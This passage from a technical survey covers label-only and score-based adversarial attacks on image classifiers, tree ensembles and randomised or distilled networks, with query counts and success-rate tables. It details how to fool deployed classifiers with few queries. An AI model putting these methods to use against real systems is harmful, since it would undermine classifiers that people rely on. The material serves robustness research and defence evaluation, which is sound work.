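cos ∠(E[estimate], ∇S) ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

Here d is the number of values in the picture, and E[estimate] is the average the attacker would get from infinitely many random directions. The cosine approaches 1 as δ shrinks, so the method has no built-in bias when δ is tiny.

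Because the bound multiplies δ by d, Chen and colleagues set δ to the current distance from the original picture divided by d. For a 224 × 224 picture at an L2 distance of 10, δ is about 0.00007, measured across the whole picture. Rounding the picture to whole brightness steps would move it thousands of times farther. An attacker who can submit only ordinary image files therefore needs a much larger δ, which weakens the bound's guarantee.

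Using a limited number of directions causes a far larger error, which the theorem doesn't cover. Ma and colleagues later calculated it for a closely related estimator. With q random perpendicular directions and a locally flat boundary, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true normal is about √(2q/πd). For 100 directions and a 224 × 224 picture, this gives 0.02, so the estimate is almost perpendicular to the true normal. On average it still points slightly toward the correct side, and many small gains add up. An attacker who could measure the exact slope in each of those 100 directions would reach a cosine of only about 0.026. Near the boundary, reading labels instead of scores therefore lowers the cosine by only about a fifth. Most of the disadvantage of using labels comes from having to find the boundary again in every round.

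Bisection stops just on the misclassified side of the boundary, so most of the labels can be the same. HopSkipJump corrects for this by subtracting the average φ from each value of φ. If 90 of 100 labels are wrong, the average is 0.8, so each wrong label gets a weight of 0.2 and each correct one gets −1.8. The rarer labels, which are more informative, therefore count nine times as much.

The experiments compared the attack with the Boundary Attack and with OPT, a method explained below that searches along rays. The table gives the median L2 size of the perturbations for 100 ImageNet pictures on ResNet-50.

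| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT | Untargeted | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | Untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack | Targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| OPT | Targeted | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| HopSkipJump | Targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump's untargeted attack made a smaller change after 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack's did after 20,000. An L2 size of 2.30 is about 1.5 brightness steps per value, and 31.95 is about 21 steps. HopSkipJump also had a version designed for L∞ size, which did much better than the Boundary Attack on that measure, but this comparison is less fair because the Boundary Attack minimises only L2 size.

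Chen and colleagues report that untargeted HopSkipJump matched white-box attacks on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, although those white-box attacks were targeted, which is harder. The change made by targeted HopSkipJump still measured 10.95 after 20,000 queries, more than eleven times the 0.96 of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Chen and colleagues suggest that a poor starting picture from the target class can trap the search in a bad solution. Their convergence proof does not rule this out, since it guarantees only that an idealised version with exact gradients reaches a point where the change is perpendicular to the boundary, and such a point can be far from the original picture.

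### Searching along rays

OPT and its successors search for the direction θ, rather than the image, that minimizes g(θ), the distance from the original at which the label first becomes wrong. This turns yes-or-no answers into a number that changes smoothly with direction, at least locally. In the example with the boundary at a first value of 1, g is 1.67 for the direction (0.6, 0.8), 1.25 for (0.8, 0.6), and 1, the minimum, for (1, 0).

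A search that ranks candidates, such as DE, could use these distances, but measuring each one takes several queries. Bisecting a range of length 1 to within 0.001 takes ten queries. OPT estimates the gradient of g by turning θ slightly in random directions and measuring the distance again each time. At ten queries per distance, testing 200 directions would take about 2,000 queries.

Sign-OPT avoids most of these queries by checking only whether the distance got shorter. Suppose the current direction is (0.6, 0.8), with a distance of 1.67. To test (0.8, 0.6), the attacker submits the picture at distance 1.67 in that direction. The model mislabels it, so the boundary there must be closer. Each direction takes one query to test, so 200 directions take 200 queries. Sign-OPT then adds the directions that shorten the distance and subtracts the others, much as HopSkipJump does at the boundary.

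HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT perform similarly. Ma and colleagues tested both on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with a vision transformer (ViT) as the target. After 1,000 queries, the mean L2 size of the perturbation was 37.8 for HopSkipJump and 51.1 for Sign-OPT. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT's was smaller, at 4.6 against 5.6.

RayS is a ray search for untargeted attacks limited by L∞ size. Like the Square Attack, it uses only extreme values, so every value of its direction is +1 or −1. It starts with +1 everywhere and flips the signs for one half of the picture, then the other half, keeping each flip that brings the boundary closer. It then does the same with quarters, eighths and so on. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, testing every block down to a size of 147 values takes 2,046 trials.

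Starting with large blocks matters because random guessing is hopeless. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, derived a bound on the number of random sign patterns that guarantees an even chance of reaching a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient. For a CIFAR-10 picture, it is about 15 trillion. (The paper prints 1.5¹³, which would be only about 195, but the formula gives 1.5 × 10¹³.)

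*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) compares two directions with fewer queries than bisection, which takes about 20 to locate both boundaries to within 0.001. An attacker needs to know only which boundary is closer, so ADBA tests both directions at the same distance. If only one direction produces a wrong label, its boundary is closer. If both labels are wrong, ADBA tries a shorter distance, and if both are correct, a longer one. However, it drops both directions immediately if neither produces a wrong label at the best distance found so far.

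In a refined version, ADBA picks the test distance from the typical distribution of boundary distances, aiming for a value that half of all directions would beat. Comparing a pair then takes four queries on average. (The printed pseudocode updates the limits of the search in the wrong order, so that it tries an even shorter distance after both directions fail. The worked example in the text has the correct order.)

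### Momentum and surrogate models

Later work improved ray search in two main ways, one of which was to add surrogate models. Prior-OPT, by Ma and colleagues, finds the surrogate's boundary along the current ray, which takes no queries to the target, and computes the surrogate's gradient there. This gives the direction that would shorten the ray fastest on the surrogate. If the two networks are similar, that direction should also shorten the ray on the target.

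The attacker still has to decide how much weight to give the surrogate's direction. A simpler variant, Prior-Sign-OPT, tests that direction with one query and gives it the same weight as each random direction. Even if the surrogate's direction matched the true gradient exactly, it would be only one of 200 equally weighted directions, and the combined estimate would have a cosine of 0.07 with the true gradient. Prior-OPT combines the random directions into one, measures how much that direction and the surrogate's each shorten the ray, and weights them accordingly.

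Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, added momentum to ray search. Their attack, ARS-OPT, accumulates earlier gradient estimates and makes the next estimate at a point further along the accumulated direction. PARS-OPT also uses surrogate models, and ARS-OPT-S draws its random directions as 56 × 56 images and enlarges them. The table gives the mean L2 size of the perturbations after 10,000 queries on 1,000 ImageNet images. Inception-v4 is a convolutional network and Swin is a transformer.

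| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted | Swin, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 11.65 | 10.64 | 32.95 | 21.73 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 9.90 | 27.53 | 25.27 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 7.21 | 24.02 | 12.99 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 3.92 | 3.99 | 15.37 | 8.31 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 3.12 | 4.90 | 21.44 | 21.45 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 3.05 | 3.23 | 17.23 | 12.20 |

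ARS-OPT, which uses momentum alone, beat Sign-OPT in three of the four columns but lost on Inception-v4 in untargeted attacks. Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised version converges faster than Sign-OPT, but the proof assumes that the distance function is smooth and convex (with a single valley), which is not guaranteed for a neural network.

Working at low resolution helped more, cutting ARS-OPT's untargeted change on Inception-v4 from 9.30 to 3.92 without a surrogate. The formula for the expected cosine suggests that this helps because there are fewer values to estimate. Designing the directions at 56 × 56 reduces the number from 268,203 to 9,408, which would make the estimate about five times as accurate if the gradient varied smoothly enough to fit that resolution. Real gradients fit only partly, so the actual gain is smaller.

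Surrogates help most in untargeted attacks, and only if they resemble the attacked model. In Ma and colleagues' tests on ViT, Sign-OPT reached a mean L2 perturbation of 4.57 after 10,000 queries. Prior-OPT did worse, at 5.20, when its only surrogate was ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Adding ConViT, a transformer like ViT, reduced Prior-OPT's mean to 3.61. In targeted attacks on ViT, Prior-OPT did worse than Sign-OPT even with both surrogates, at 17.12 against 13.87. Different networks arrange their classes differently, so a ray that leads to the target class in the attacked model may lead to another class in the surrogate.

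The gains were largest on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Xu and colleagues counted an untargeted attack as successful if the L2 size of its change to the picture corresponded to at most about 8 brightness steps per value. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT had succeeded on 19.4% of pictures, ARS-OPT on 30.7% and PARS-OPT with two surrogates on 78.8%. An attacker without a suitable surrogate could still use ARS-OPT.

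### Better starting directions

When an attacker can make only a few hundred queries, success depends heavily on the first direction. DPAttack, designed by Liu and colleagues, chooses this direction without any queries. It cuts the original picture into small blocks and describes each block as a mixture of light and dark waves. It then measures how much each wave's strength varies across the picture, makes random noise with the same variation, and keeps only the signs of the result. Networks tend to be most sensitive to the waves that vary most in natural pictures, so this noise gives a better first direction than uniform random noise.

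On ResNet-50, the average L∞ distance to the boundary in this direction was 0.078, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 for the usual starting directions. An attacker with a limit of 0.05 can therefore cover more than half of that average distance before the search begins.

DPAttack's search resembles ADBA's, but DPAttack flips runs of neighbouring values that share a sign, while ADBA flips blocks of equal length. This leaves 6,000 to 20,000 units to search, depending on the block size, instead of about 150,000 values. The table shows untargeted success rates on ResNet-50 for 200 ImageNet pictures with an L∞ limit of 0.05.

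| Query limit | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DPAttack's advantage is large at 50 queries and disappears by 5,000. The new starting direction doesn't explain all of it. In a test on a vision transformer with 500 queries, ADBA's search succeeded on 75.5% of pictures whether it started from the new direction or from +1 everywhere. With DPAttack's search, the new direction raised the rate from 75.5% to 85.5%. The better start evidently helps only when the search preserves the starting pattern.

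Liu and colleagues also ran HopSkipJump, which succeeded on only 21.0% of pictures with 5,000 queries. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' results on a ResNet-50 network, where HopSkipJump's median L∞ size was 0.017 after the same number of queries. More than half of those pictures would have counted as successes under the limit of 0.05. Different settings probably account for much of the gap, and the comparison with RayS and ADBA is a better guide.

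At this size limit, untargeted label-only attacks now need as few queries as many score-based ones. When DPAttack succeeded within the 1,000-query limit, it took an average of 131 queries and a median of 36. The score-based bandit attack averaged 1,117 under the same L∞ limit, though against a different model, Inception-v3. Untargeted label-only attacks at this limit no longer need the thousands of queries that *Random Logit Scaling* says label-only attacks require.

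Targeted attacks remain much harder, because almost any large change gives a picture some wrong label, but few lead to one chosen class. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) picked a target class for each ImageNet picture and built a direction of +1s and −1s from the difference between that picture and another. When the other picture came from the target class, 10.1% of the directions led to that class at some distance, compared with only 0.5% when it came from a different class.

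GuidedRay therefore alters a picture of the target class at random, by rotating it, cropping it, changing its colours or adding noise. It turns the result into a direction and tests it with a single query. When a direction reaches the target class, the attack refines it as RayS would. These are the targeted success rates after 5,000 queries, with 1,000 pictures from each dataset:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, L∞ limit 0.03 | ImageNet, L∞ limit 0.2 |
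|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.0% | 6.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 51.8% | 35.5% |
| RayS | 38.9% | 0% |
| GuidedRay | 81.0% | 40.2% |

RayS failed on ImageNet because it starts without a picture of the target class. GuidedRay's ImageNet success rate rose to 77.4% when it had 30 target pictures to choose from instead of one.

The ImageNet limit of 0.2 allows changes of up to 51 brightness steps, which people can easily see. NES, which reads scores, succeeded in nearly all its targeted attacks with a limit of 0.05, though it was allowed far more queries. Scores help an attacker much more when the attack needs a particular wrong answer than when any wrong answer will do.

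### Few-pixel changes from labels alone

The attacks described so far change nearly every value slightly. An attacker who wants to change only a few pixels can also start from a misclassified picture and restore as many pixels as possible. The Pointwise attack does this greedily, returning pixels to their original colours as long as the label stays wrong. Trying each pixel separately takes 50,176 queries for one pass over a 224 × 224 picture.

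SparseEvo, which Vo and colleagues published in 2022, two years before their score-based BruSLeAttack, uses evolution to reduce the number of queries. *SegPAR* (2026) describes SparseEvo's candidates as lists of zeros and ones, where a 1 keeps the changed colour at a location and a 0 restores the original. The changed colours are fixed, so the search only chooses locations. Like Pointwise, SparseEvo must start from a successful attack.

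An evolutionary search using only labels can work where single-pixel DE stalls, because it can compare candidates by how much of the picture they change. Candidates that restore the correct label are useless, but among those that keep the wrong label, the search can prefer the smaller changes, combine them and restore more pixels. In a single-pixel attack, every candidate changes just one pixel, so the search cannot rank them by the size of the change.

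According to *RLGPA* (2026), SparseEvo performs strongly against both convolutional networks and transformers. Its pixel and query counts are hard to compare with those of score-based attacks, because the two kinds of attack measure success differently. For Sparse-RS, Croce and colleagues counted the queries until the label changed, and the median was 25 for 150 pixels on VGG-16. SparseEvo starts from a picture that already has a wrong label and reduces the number of changed pixels as it makes more queries. The closest equivalent to those 25 queries would be the number SparseEvo needs to get down to 150 changed pixels.

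Even that comparison would not isolate the quality of the search, because Sparse-RS uses scores, while SparseEvo uses only labels. RLGPA therefore groups SparseEvo and Pointwise separately from Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack. A fairer test of evolutionary search would compare SparseEvo with another label-only search that starts from the same misclassified picture, and count the pixels each still changes after the same number of queries.

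## Experiments on models with no usable gradient

Su and colleagues wrote that differential evolution could attack models without a gradient, but they tested only ordinary networks. Other researchers have used other methods to attack models with no usable gradient. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers have no gradient for an attacker to follow. Some networks have one, but their design or training flattens it. The output of other models is partly random, so the same picture can get two different labels.

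### One tree with one split

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one input value with a threshold. The results lead to a leaf, which holds the output. Suppose a tree has one test, on a value x, and gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 if x is below 0.5 and 0.2 otherwise. The original input is x = 0.3.

An attacker who estimates slopes as ZOO does might submit 0.299 and 0.301. The model returns 0.9 for both, so the estimated slope is zero. The estimate is accurate because the output is flat there, but the attacker can't use it to decide whether to raise or lower the input.

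A label-only attacker who knows that x = 0.9 gets the wrong label can bisect the gap between 0.3 and 0.9. The label is wrong at 0.6, correct at 0.45 and wrong at 0.525. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries locate the split to within 0.6/1,024, or about 0.0006. A change of just over 0.2 is enough to make the tree misclassify the input.

The attack needs no gradient, but it needs queries that return different answers. A score-based attacker can also get these, for example when one query returns a score of 0.3 and another returns 0.6.

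With more than one input value, the attacker also has to choose a direction, and a ray search such as OPT can do this on trees too. Cheng, Le and colleagues explain in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) that the distance to the boundary is usually a continuous function of the direction, even when the model's output is not continuous. The distance can jump, for example, when a ray just misses a corner of the misclassified region and must travel much farther to reach a wrong label.

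### Exact attacks on tree ensembles

Practical models add up the outputs of many trees. In boosted trees, each tree learns to correct the errors of the earlier ones. In a random forest, the trees learn separately from random samples of the data. The trees' thresholds together divide the possible inputs into boxes, and every input in a box gets the same output. The smallest adversarial change therefore moves the input to the edge of the nearest box with a wrong label.

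An attacker who can read the model can search for that box exactly. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turned the search into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers:

1. Give each threshold a variable that is 1 if the altered input is below it and 0 otherwise.
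2. Require consistent answers. An input below 0.2, for example, must also be below 0.5.
3. Require each tree to use the one leaf that its answers lead to.
4. Require the sum of the leaves to give the wrong label.
5. Ask a solver for the smallest change that meets these requirements.

If the solver finishes, its answer is the true minimum. If it reports that the program has no solution, no adversarial example exists, as *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out. A failed black-box attack doesn't prove this. However, Kantchelian and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

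The experiments tested seven models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s, using 100 pictures that all seven classified correctly. On the full test set, the model made of 1,000 boosted trees misclassified 0.25% of pictures and the random forest 0.20%, about the same as a small neural network. But these two tree models were the easiest to fool, whether the size of the change to the picture was measured by L0, L2, L∞ or L1 (the sum of the absolute changes).

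The comparison with the neural network is slightly biased against the trees. The solver couldn't handle the network or the model that seemed most robust, a support vector machine with curved boundaries, so Kantchelian and colleagues attacked those two with inexact methods that may have missed smaller changes. But the solver found the exact minimum change for the two linear models and a combination of linear models, and all three were more robust than the trees.

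This result is a problem for the theory that adversarial examples exist because networks behave almost linearly over short distances. The trees were easier to fool than the network, even though the output of a tree ensemble is a step function, which is far from linear.

Finding the best single-pixel change is also much easier for trees. Changing a pixel has no effect unless its value crosses a threshold in one of the trees' questions. With a depth of four, each of the 1,000 trees has at most 15 questions, so 15,000 candidates are enough to cover the effects of every single-pixel change. A model-independent search would have to try all 199,920 variants. Kantchelian and colleagues designed a faster method that visits each question at most once, and used it to change the most damaging pixels one after another.

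They then retrained the boosted trees on more than 11 million adversarial pictures made this way, each with up to 28 changed pixels. The new model withstood few-pixel changes better than any of the original seven, but by the other three measures it was easier to fool than before retraining. It was also much harder to analyse, and the solver was still running after a day.

### Label-only attacks on trees

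Cheng and colleagues ran OPT on boosted trees without inspecting the model. On MNIST, they attacked both a tree model with 98.09% accuracy and a convolutional network with 99.5% accuracy, which allows a rough comparison. The table gives the mean L2 size of the changes made in untargeted attacks.

| Boosted trees: queries | Mean L2 size | Network: queries | Mean L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,125 | 0.611 | 22,940 | 1.188 |
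| 11,858 | 0.558 | 51,683 | 1.049 |
| 32,230 | 0.551 | 126,486 | 1.011 |

Fooling the tree model took about half as large a change as fooling the network, and OPT found that change with far fewer queries. Kantchelian and colleagues had already measured the vulnerability of boosted trees exactly, although Cheng and colleagues describe their own result as the first demonstration of it.

The perturbation size for the trees hardly fell after 11,858 queries, so OPT had either come close to the true minimum or got stuck. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) settled this question for OPT's successor, Sign-OPT, and for HopSkipJump by comparing them with the exact solver.

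They included two attacks designed for trees. Cube, a score-based attack much like the Square Attack, moves a few values at a time to the L∞ limit and keeps the change if the margin falls. LT-Attack, their own white-box method, moves from box to box by changing the leaf of one tree at a time. The table gives the mean L∞ size of the changes on boosted trees. HIGGS contains measurements of simulated particle collisions, and Fashion-MNIST contains small grey pictures of clothes.

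| Data | Exact minimum | LT-Attack | Cube | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer records | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.530 | 0.256 | 0.258 |
| HIGGS | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0.155 |
| MNIST | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.117 | 0.195 |

On the small medical dataset, the label-only attacks came within about 16% of the minimum. On MNIST, HopSkipJump's changes were 8 times too large and Sign-OPT's 14 times. The true minimum there is less than 4 brightness steps out of 255, while HopSkipJump needed about 30. The gap was even wider for L2 size, where HopSkipJump's average was 1.45 and the true minimum 0.043. (For the three larger datasets, the exact L∞ averages cover only 50 examples instead of 500, because the solver was so slow.)

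Label-only attacks get stuck because of the shape of the boundary. Suppose the original is at (0, 0), and the label is wrong wherever both values exceed 0.2 and also wherever the first value exceeds 0.25. An attack that has reached the corner at (0.2, 0.2) is 0.28 away from the original, while the best solution, (0.25, 0), is 0.25 away. To get there along the boundary, the attack has to pass through (0.25, 0.2), which is 0.32 away, so an attack that takes small steps and keeps only improvements will stay in the corner. A tree ensemble can have many such corners.

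LT-Attack is less likely to get stuck, because changing one leaf can take it to a distant box. It took 0.24 seconds per MNIST picture, compared with 375 seconds for the solver. On HIGGS, the solver took 52 minutes per example.

These errors can distort comparisons between models. Zhang and colleagues also attacked boosted trees that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. On MNIST, this training raised the exact minimum from 0.014 to 0.270, a factor of about 19. HopSkipJump's average rose only from 0.117 to 0.389, a factor of 3.3. A researcher using HopSkipJump alone would have greatly underestimated the benefit of the training, because the attack made the original model look much more robust than it was.

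Cube's results are the closest evidence for Su and colleagues' claim about models without a gradient. Like differential evolution, Cube compares scores after large changes, though it isn't an evolutionary search. In a model with hundreds of trees, a large change usually crosses several thresholds and so alters the score. Cube found smaller adversarial changes than both label-only attacks on three of the four datasets in the table. It did much worse on the breast cancer records, so using scores doesn't guarantee a better result.

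### A random forest that sees only black and white

HopSkipJump was tested on an MNIST model with two obstacles to using gradients. The model first set each pixel to 0 or 1, depending on whether its brightness exceeded a threshold, and then passed the result to a random forest. It was 96% accurate with a threshold of 0.1 and 94.5% accurate with a threshold of 0.5.

At the lower threshold, about 96% of HopSkipJump's adversarial examples had an L2 size of at most 3 after 1,000 queries. The limit of 3 was loose, which makes this result less impressive. Raising all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L2 size of only 2.8, so the limit almost allowed the attack to turn the entire thresholded picture the forest receives white.

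The higher threshold is a better test because turning a black pixel white then takes a change of 0.5, so a perturbation with an L2 size of 3 can turn only 36 black pixels white. HopSkipJump needed 3,000 queries to reduce its median perturbation size to 3, and 25,000 to reach that size on 99% of images. The Boundary Attack's median was still 5 after 25,000 queries. HopSkipJump's use of failed steps seems to matter more when most small steps change nothing.

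### Nearest neighbours and transfer between model types

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training pictures and gives a new picture the most common label among the few closest to it. The label can change only when the set of neighbours changes, so the output is flat almost everywhere. If the classifier uses a single neighbour, the boundary between two training pictures of different classes runs halfway between them. Bisecting the line from the original to a picture of another class should therefore find a boundary, as it does for a tree.

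Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, took another route and tested whether adversarial examples made on one type of model fool the others. They used MNIST and five types of model: a neural network, logistic regression (a simple linear model), a linear support vector machine, a single decision tree and nearest neighbours. They also let the five vote as an ensemble. For the network, logistic regression and nearest neighbours, they made the examples with the fast gradient sign method. (Nearest neighbours have no useful gradient, so this requires a smoothed version of the classifier.)

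| Examples made on | Tested on | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Support vector machine | 91.43% |
| Logistic regression | Decision tree | 87.42% |
| Logistic regression | Vote of all five | 44.14% |
| Each of the five types | Decision tree | 47.20–89.29% |
| Each of the five types | Neural network | 0.82–38.27% |

An attacker can fool a decision tree with adversarial examples made using the gradient of a logistic regression. The decision tree was the most vulnerable target, and the neural network was the least vulnerable. Nearest-neighbour models were also fairly robust to examples made on other types of model.

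The table isn't a fair ranking because the changes differed in size. The average L1 size was 11.5% for most types but 1.05% for examples made on the tree, so low rates for those examples may only reflect their smaller changes. The fast gradient sign method could shift every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, a change people can easily see.

In another test, Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each type on separate sets of 10,000 pictures. More than 94% of the examples made on one logistic regression fooled the others, and at least 49% transferred between networks. The rates were lower for support vector machines, trees and nearest neighbours. Papernot and colleagues suggest that trees and nearest neighbours may resist transfer because they aren't differentiable. But the decision tree was also the easiest model to fool with examples from other types, so the lack of a gradient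 can't be much protection. A likelier explanation is that a small change made for one tree only just crosses that tree's thresholds, which differ from those of other trees.

Papernot and colleagues also trained surrogates on labels they obtained through queries. These surrogates gave the same labels as neural networks, logistic regressions, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers on more than 80% of inputs.

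### Networks that hide their gradient

Gradient masking is a defence or design that makes gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. The best-known case is defensive distillation, which changes the softmax by dividing every logit by a number T, called the temperature:

1. Train a first network with a high T.
2. Train a second network of the same design, also with a high T, to reproduce the first network's probabilities.
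3. Use the second network with T = 1.

Training with a high T makes the network produce large logits, which are no longer divided by that high T once T is set back to 1. With T = 20, the cat picture's logits of 4, 3 and 1 would become 80, 60 and 20. The probability of "dog" is then about two in a billion, and the probability of "cat" rounds to exactly 1 in single precision. The loss gradient that white-box attacks usually follow is then zero, even though the cat logit is still ahead by the same proportion.

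In early tests, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%. It returned to almost 100% when Carlini and Wagner applied the attacks to the logits instead of the probabilities. A score-based attacker who sees only the rounded probabilities can't do this, because small changes to the picture leave the scores at 1 and 0.

However, the label still changes at the decision boundary. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on distilled networks that the fast gradient sign method had completely failed to fool. The table gives the median squared L2 size of the change to the input, divided by the number of input values.

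| Data | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0036 | 0.0042 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0000056 | 0.000013 |

The changes were 8% longer on the distilled MNIST network and about 50% longer on the CIFAR-10 one. Brendel and colleagues call the sizes fairly similar, which is more accurate for MNIST than for CIFAR-10. Distillation gave both networks far less protection than the 0.5% figure had suggested.

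HopSkipJump gave a similar result on a distilled MNIST network. With an L∞ limit of 0.3, it succeeded on 86% of images after 1,000 queries and 99% after 50,000. On a network trained on adversarial examples, it succeeded on only 11.0% after 50,000 queries, and an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 7.4%. When label-only and gradient-based attacks both usually fail, a more distant decision boundary is a more likely explanation than gradient masking.

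These experiments suggest checking white-box results against a black-box attack. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box attack does better, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples and its low success rate is not evidence of robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises researchers to try at least one attack that uses no gradient and one that reads only labels. The HopSkipJump paper recommends its attack as a first test of new defences. Passing this check does not show that a model is robust, because both kinds of attack can fail on a vulnerable model, as the label-only attacks on boosted trees nearly did.

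Brendel and colleagues also warn that some training methods make the model's score flat around each picture, with sharp changes at the edge of the flat region. An attack then can't use the true gradient or an estimate of it from small changes in the score. Adding ZOO to a white-box test would therefore not expose this kind of masking, but a label-only attack or a search with large steps might.

### Models that answer at random

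Some defences add randomness instead. A model might add noise to each picture, crop it at random or switch off random parts of the network (dropout). The same query can then return different labels.

This makes bisection unreliable. In the one-split example, if the first query, at 0.6, returns the correct label by mistake, the search moves to the interval between 0.6 and 0.9. Every query there should return a wrong label, so the search settles near 0.6 instead of 0.5. HopSkipJump's bisection takes about 15 queries on an MNIST picture. If 5% of the returned labels are false, the chance of getting at least one false label is 54%.

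*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) measured the effect by replacing some of an MNIST model's labels with random ones. The table gives the median L2 distance to the boundary, divided by the square root of the number of values.

| Labels replaced | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, best of three | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
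| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

In the middle column, the attack submits each picture three times and takes the majority label. This helps at 5% but uses more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump. At 10%, its changes are still twice as large as PopSkipJump's.

PopSkipJump replaces the bisection with a statistical search. It assumes that the probability of the correct label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the two pictures. The unknowns are the curve's centre, its steepness and the share of random answers. After each query, the attack updates its estimates of all three and picks the next query that should give the most information about them. The search stops when further queries would use up more queries than they save in the next step.

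The next step estimates the direction of the boundary, as HopSkipJump does, but adjusts the number of random directions *n* to the noise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived the expected cosine between the estimate and the true direction:

cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + (d − 1)/(nα²))

Here *d* is the number of values in the picture. For queries centred on a sharp boundary, α = (1 − 2ε)√(2/π), where ε is the chance of a false answer. The expression above reduces to the previous section's √(2q/πd) when there is no noise and *n* is much smaller than *d*.

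To keep the same accuracy, the attacker has to multiply *n* by 1/(1 − 2ε)². If 5% of the answers are false, the attacker needs 23% more directions, and if 10% are false, 56% more. An attack that doesn't rely on individual answers can therefore overcome moderate noise with relatively few extra directions. At 45%, the attacker needs 100 times as many directions, and at 50% the answers contain no information.

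PopSkipJump also tests directions with larger steps than HopSkipJump, more than 200 times larger on MNIST. If the label changes gradually from mostly correct to mostly wrong, two points very close to the boundary give almost the same mixture of answers, so the attacker has to move farther to see a difference. On networks without noise, the larger steps worked about as well as HopSkipJump's. This helps an attacker who can submit only ordinary image files, which can't store HopSkipJump's tiny steps.

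Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested PopSkipJump on 500 pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, against randomised defences that included dropout, noise added to the picture, and random cropping and resizing. In each case, PopSkipJump's adversarial pictures were about as close to the originals as those HopSkipJump found on the same network without the defence. They conclude that these defences offer almost no extra robustness against label-only attacks. Athalye and others had already defeated many randomised defences in 2018, but with white-box attacks.

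The distances understate the change an attacker needs for a reliable result, because they are measured to the point where the correct label and a wrong one are equally likely. A picture at that point fools the model only about half of the time. The researchers also used the model's true probabilities to locate the point, which a black-box attacker couldn't do. At high noise levels, an attack could take a million queries per picture.

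Randomness hinders attacks less when the model averages it out. Region-based classification classifies random points around the picture and returns only the most common label, so repeated queries almost always give the same answer, except close to the boundary. On MNIST, the ordinary HopSkipJump attack with a less precise bisection succeeded on 82% of pictures at an L∞ size of 0.3 with 2,000 queries.

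### Which models remain costly to attack

An attacker can fool trees, distilled networks and randomised networks without a usable gradient because all of them have a boundary close to ordinary inputs, and the attacker can tell from their answers, at least on average, which side of it a query is on. The difficulty of the attack depends on how much information each answer gives and how far away the boundary is.

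Very noisy models are hard to attack because the attacker has to repeat so many queries. The black-and-white forest with a threshold of 0.5 is also hard to attack, because small changes to most pixels have no effect. For the network trained on adversarial examples, the main obstacle appears to be the distance to the decision boundary, which more queries can't reduce. By contrast, small changes can fool standard tree ensembles, but a solver can take an hour or a day to find the smallest one.

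HopSkipJumpAttack suggests another way to make attacks harder: adding an "unknown" class for low-confidence inputs. Suppose the one-split tree returned "unknown" between 0.4 and 0.6. An attacker could still bisect, treating "unknown" as a failure, and would find the edge at 0.6 just as quickly. But the smallest change that produces a wrong label would rise from 0.2 to 0.3, and the tree would return "unknown" for some legitimate inputs.

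## Experiments with defences

Defensive distillation hid the gradient but left the decision boundary close to ordinary pictures. Other defences reduce the effect of a few changed pixels, make the model's answers less accurate, or stop the attacker from sending the model thousands of similar queries.

Researchers usually measure robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly after an attack. An attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, so a test against a fixed attack shows only that the defence stops that attack at those settings. This result is useful when the attacker runs standard software. To learn more, researchers adapt the attack to the defence and measure how far robust accuracy falls.

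### Filters and pixel repair

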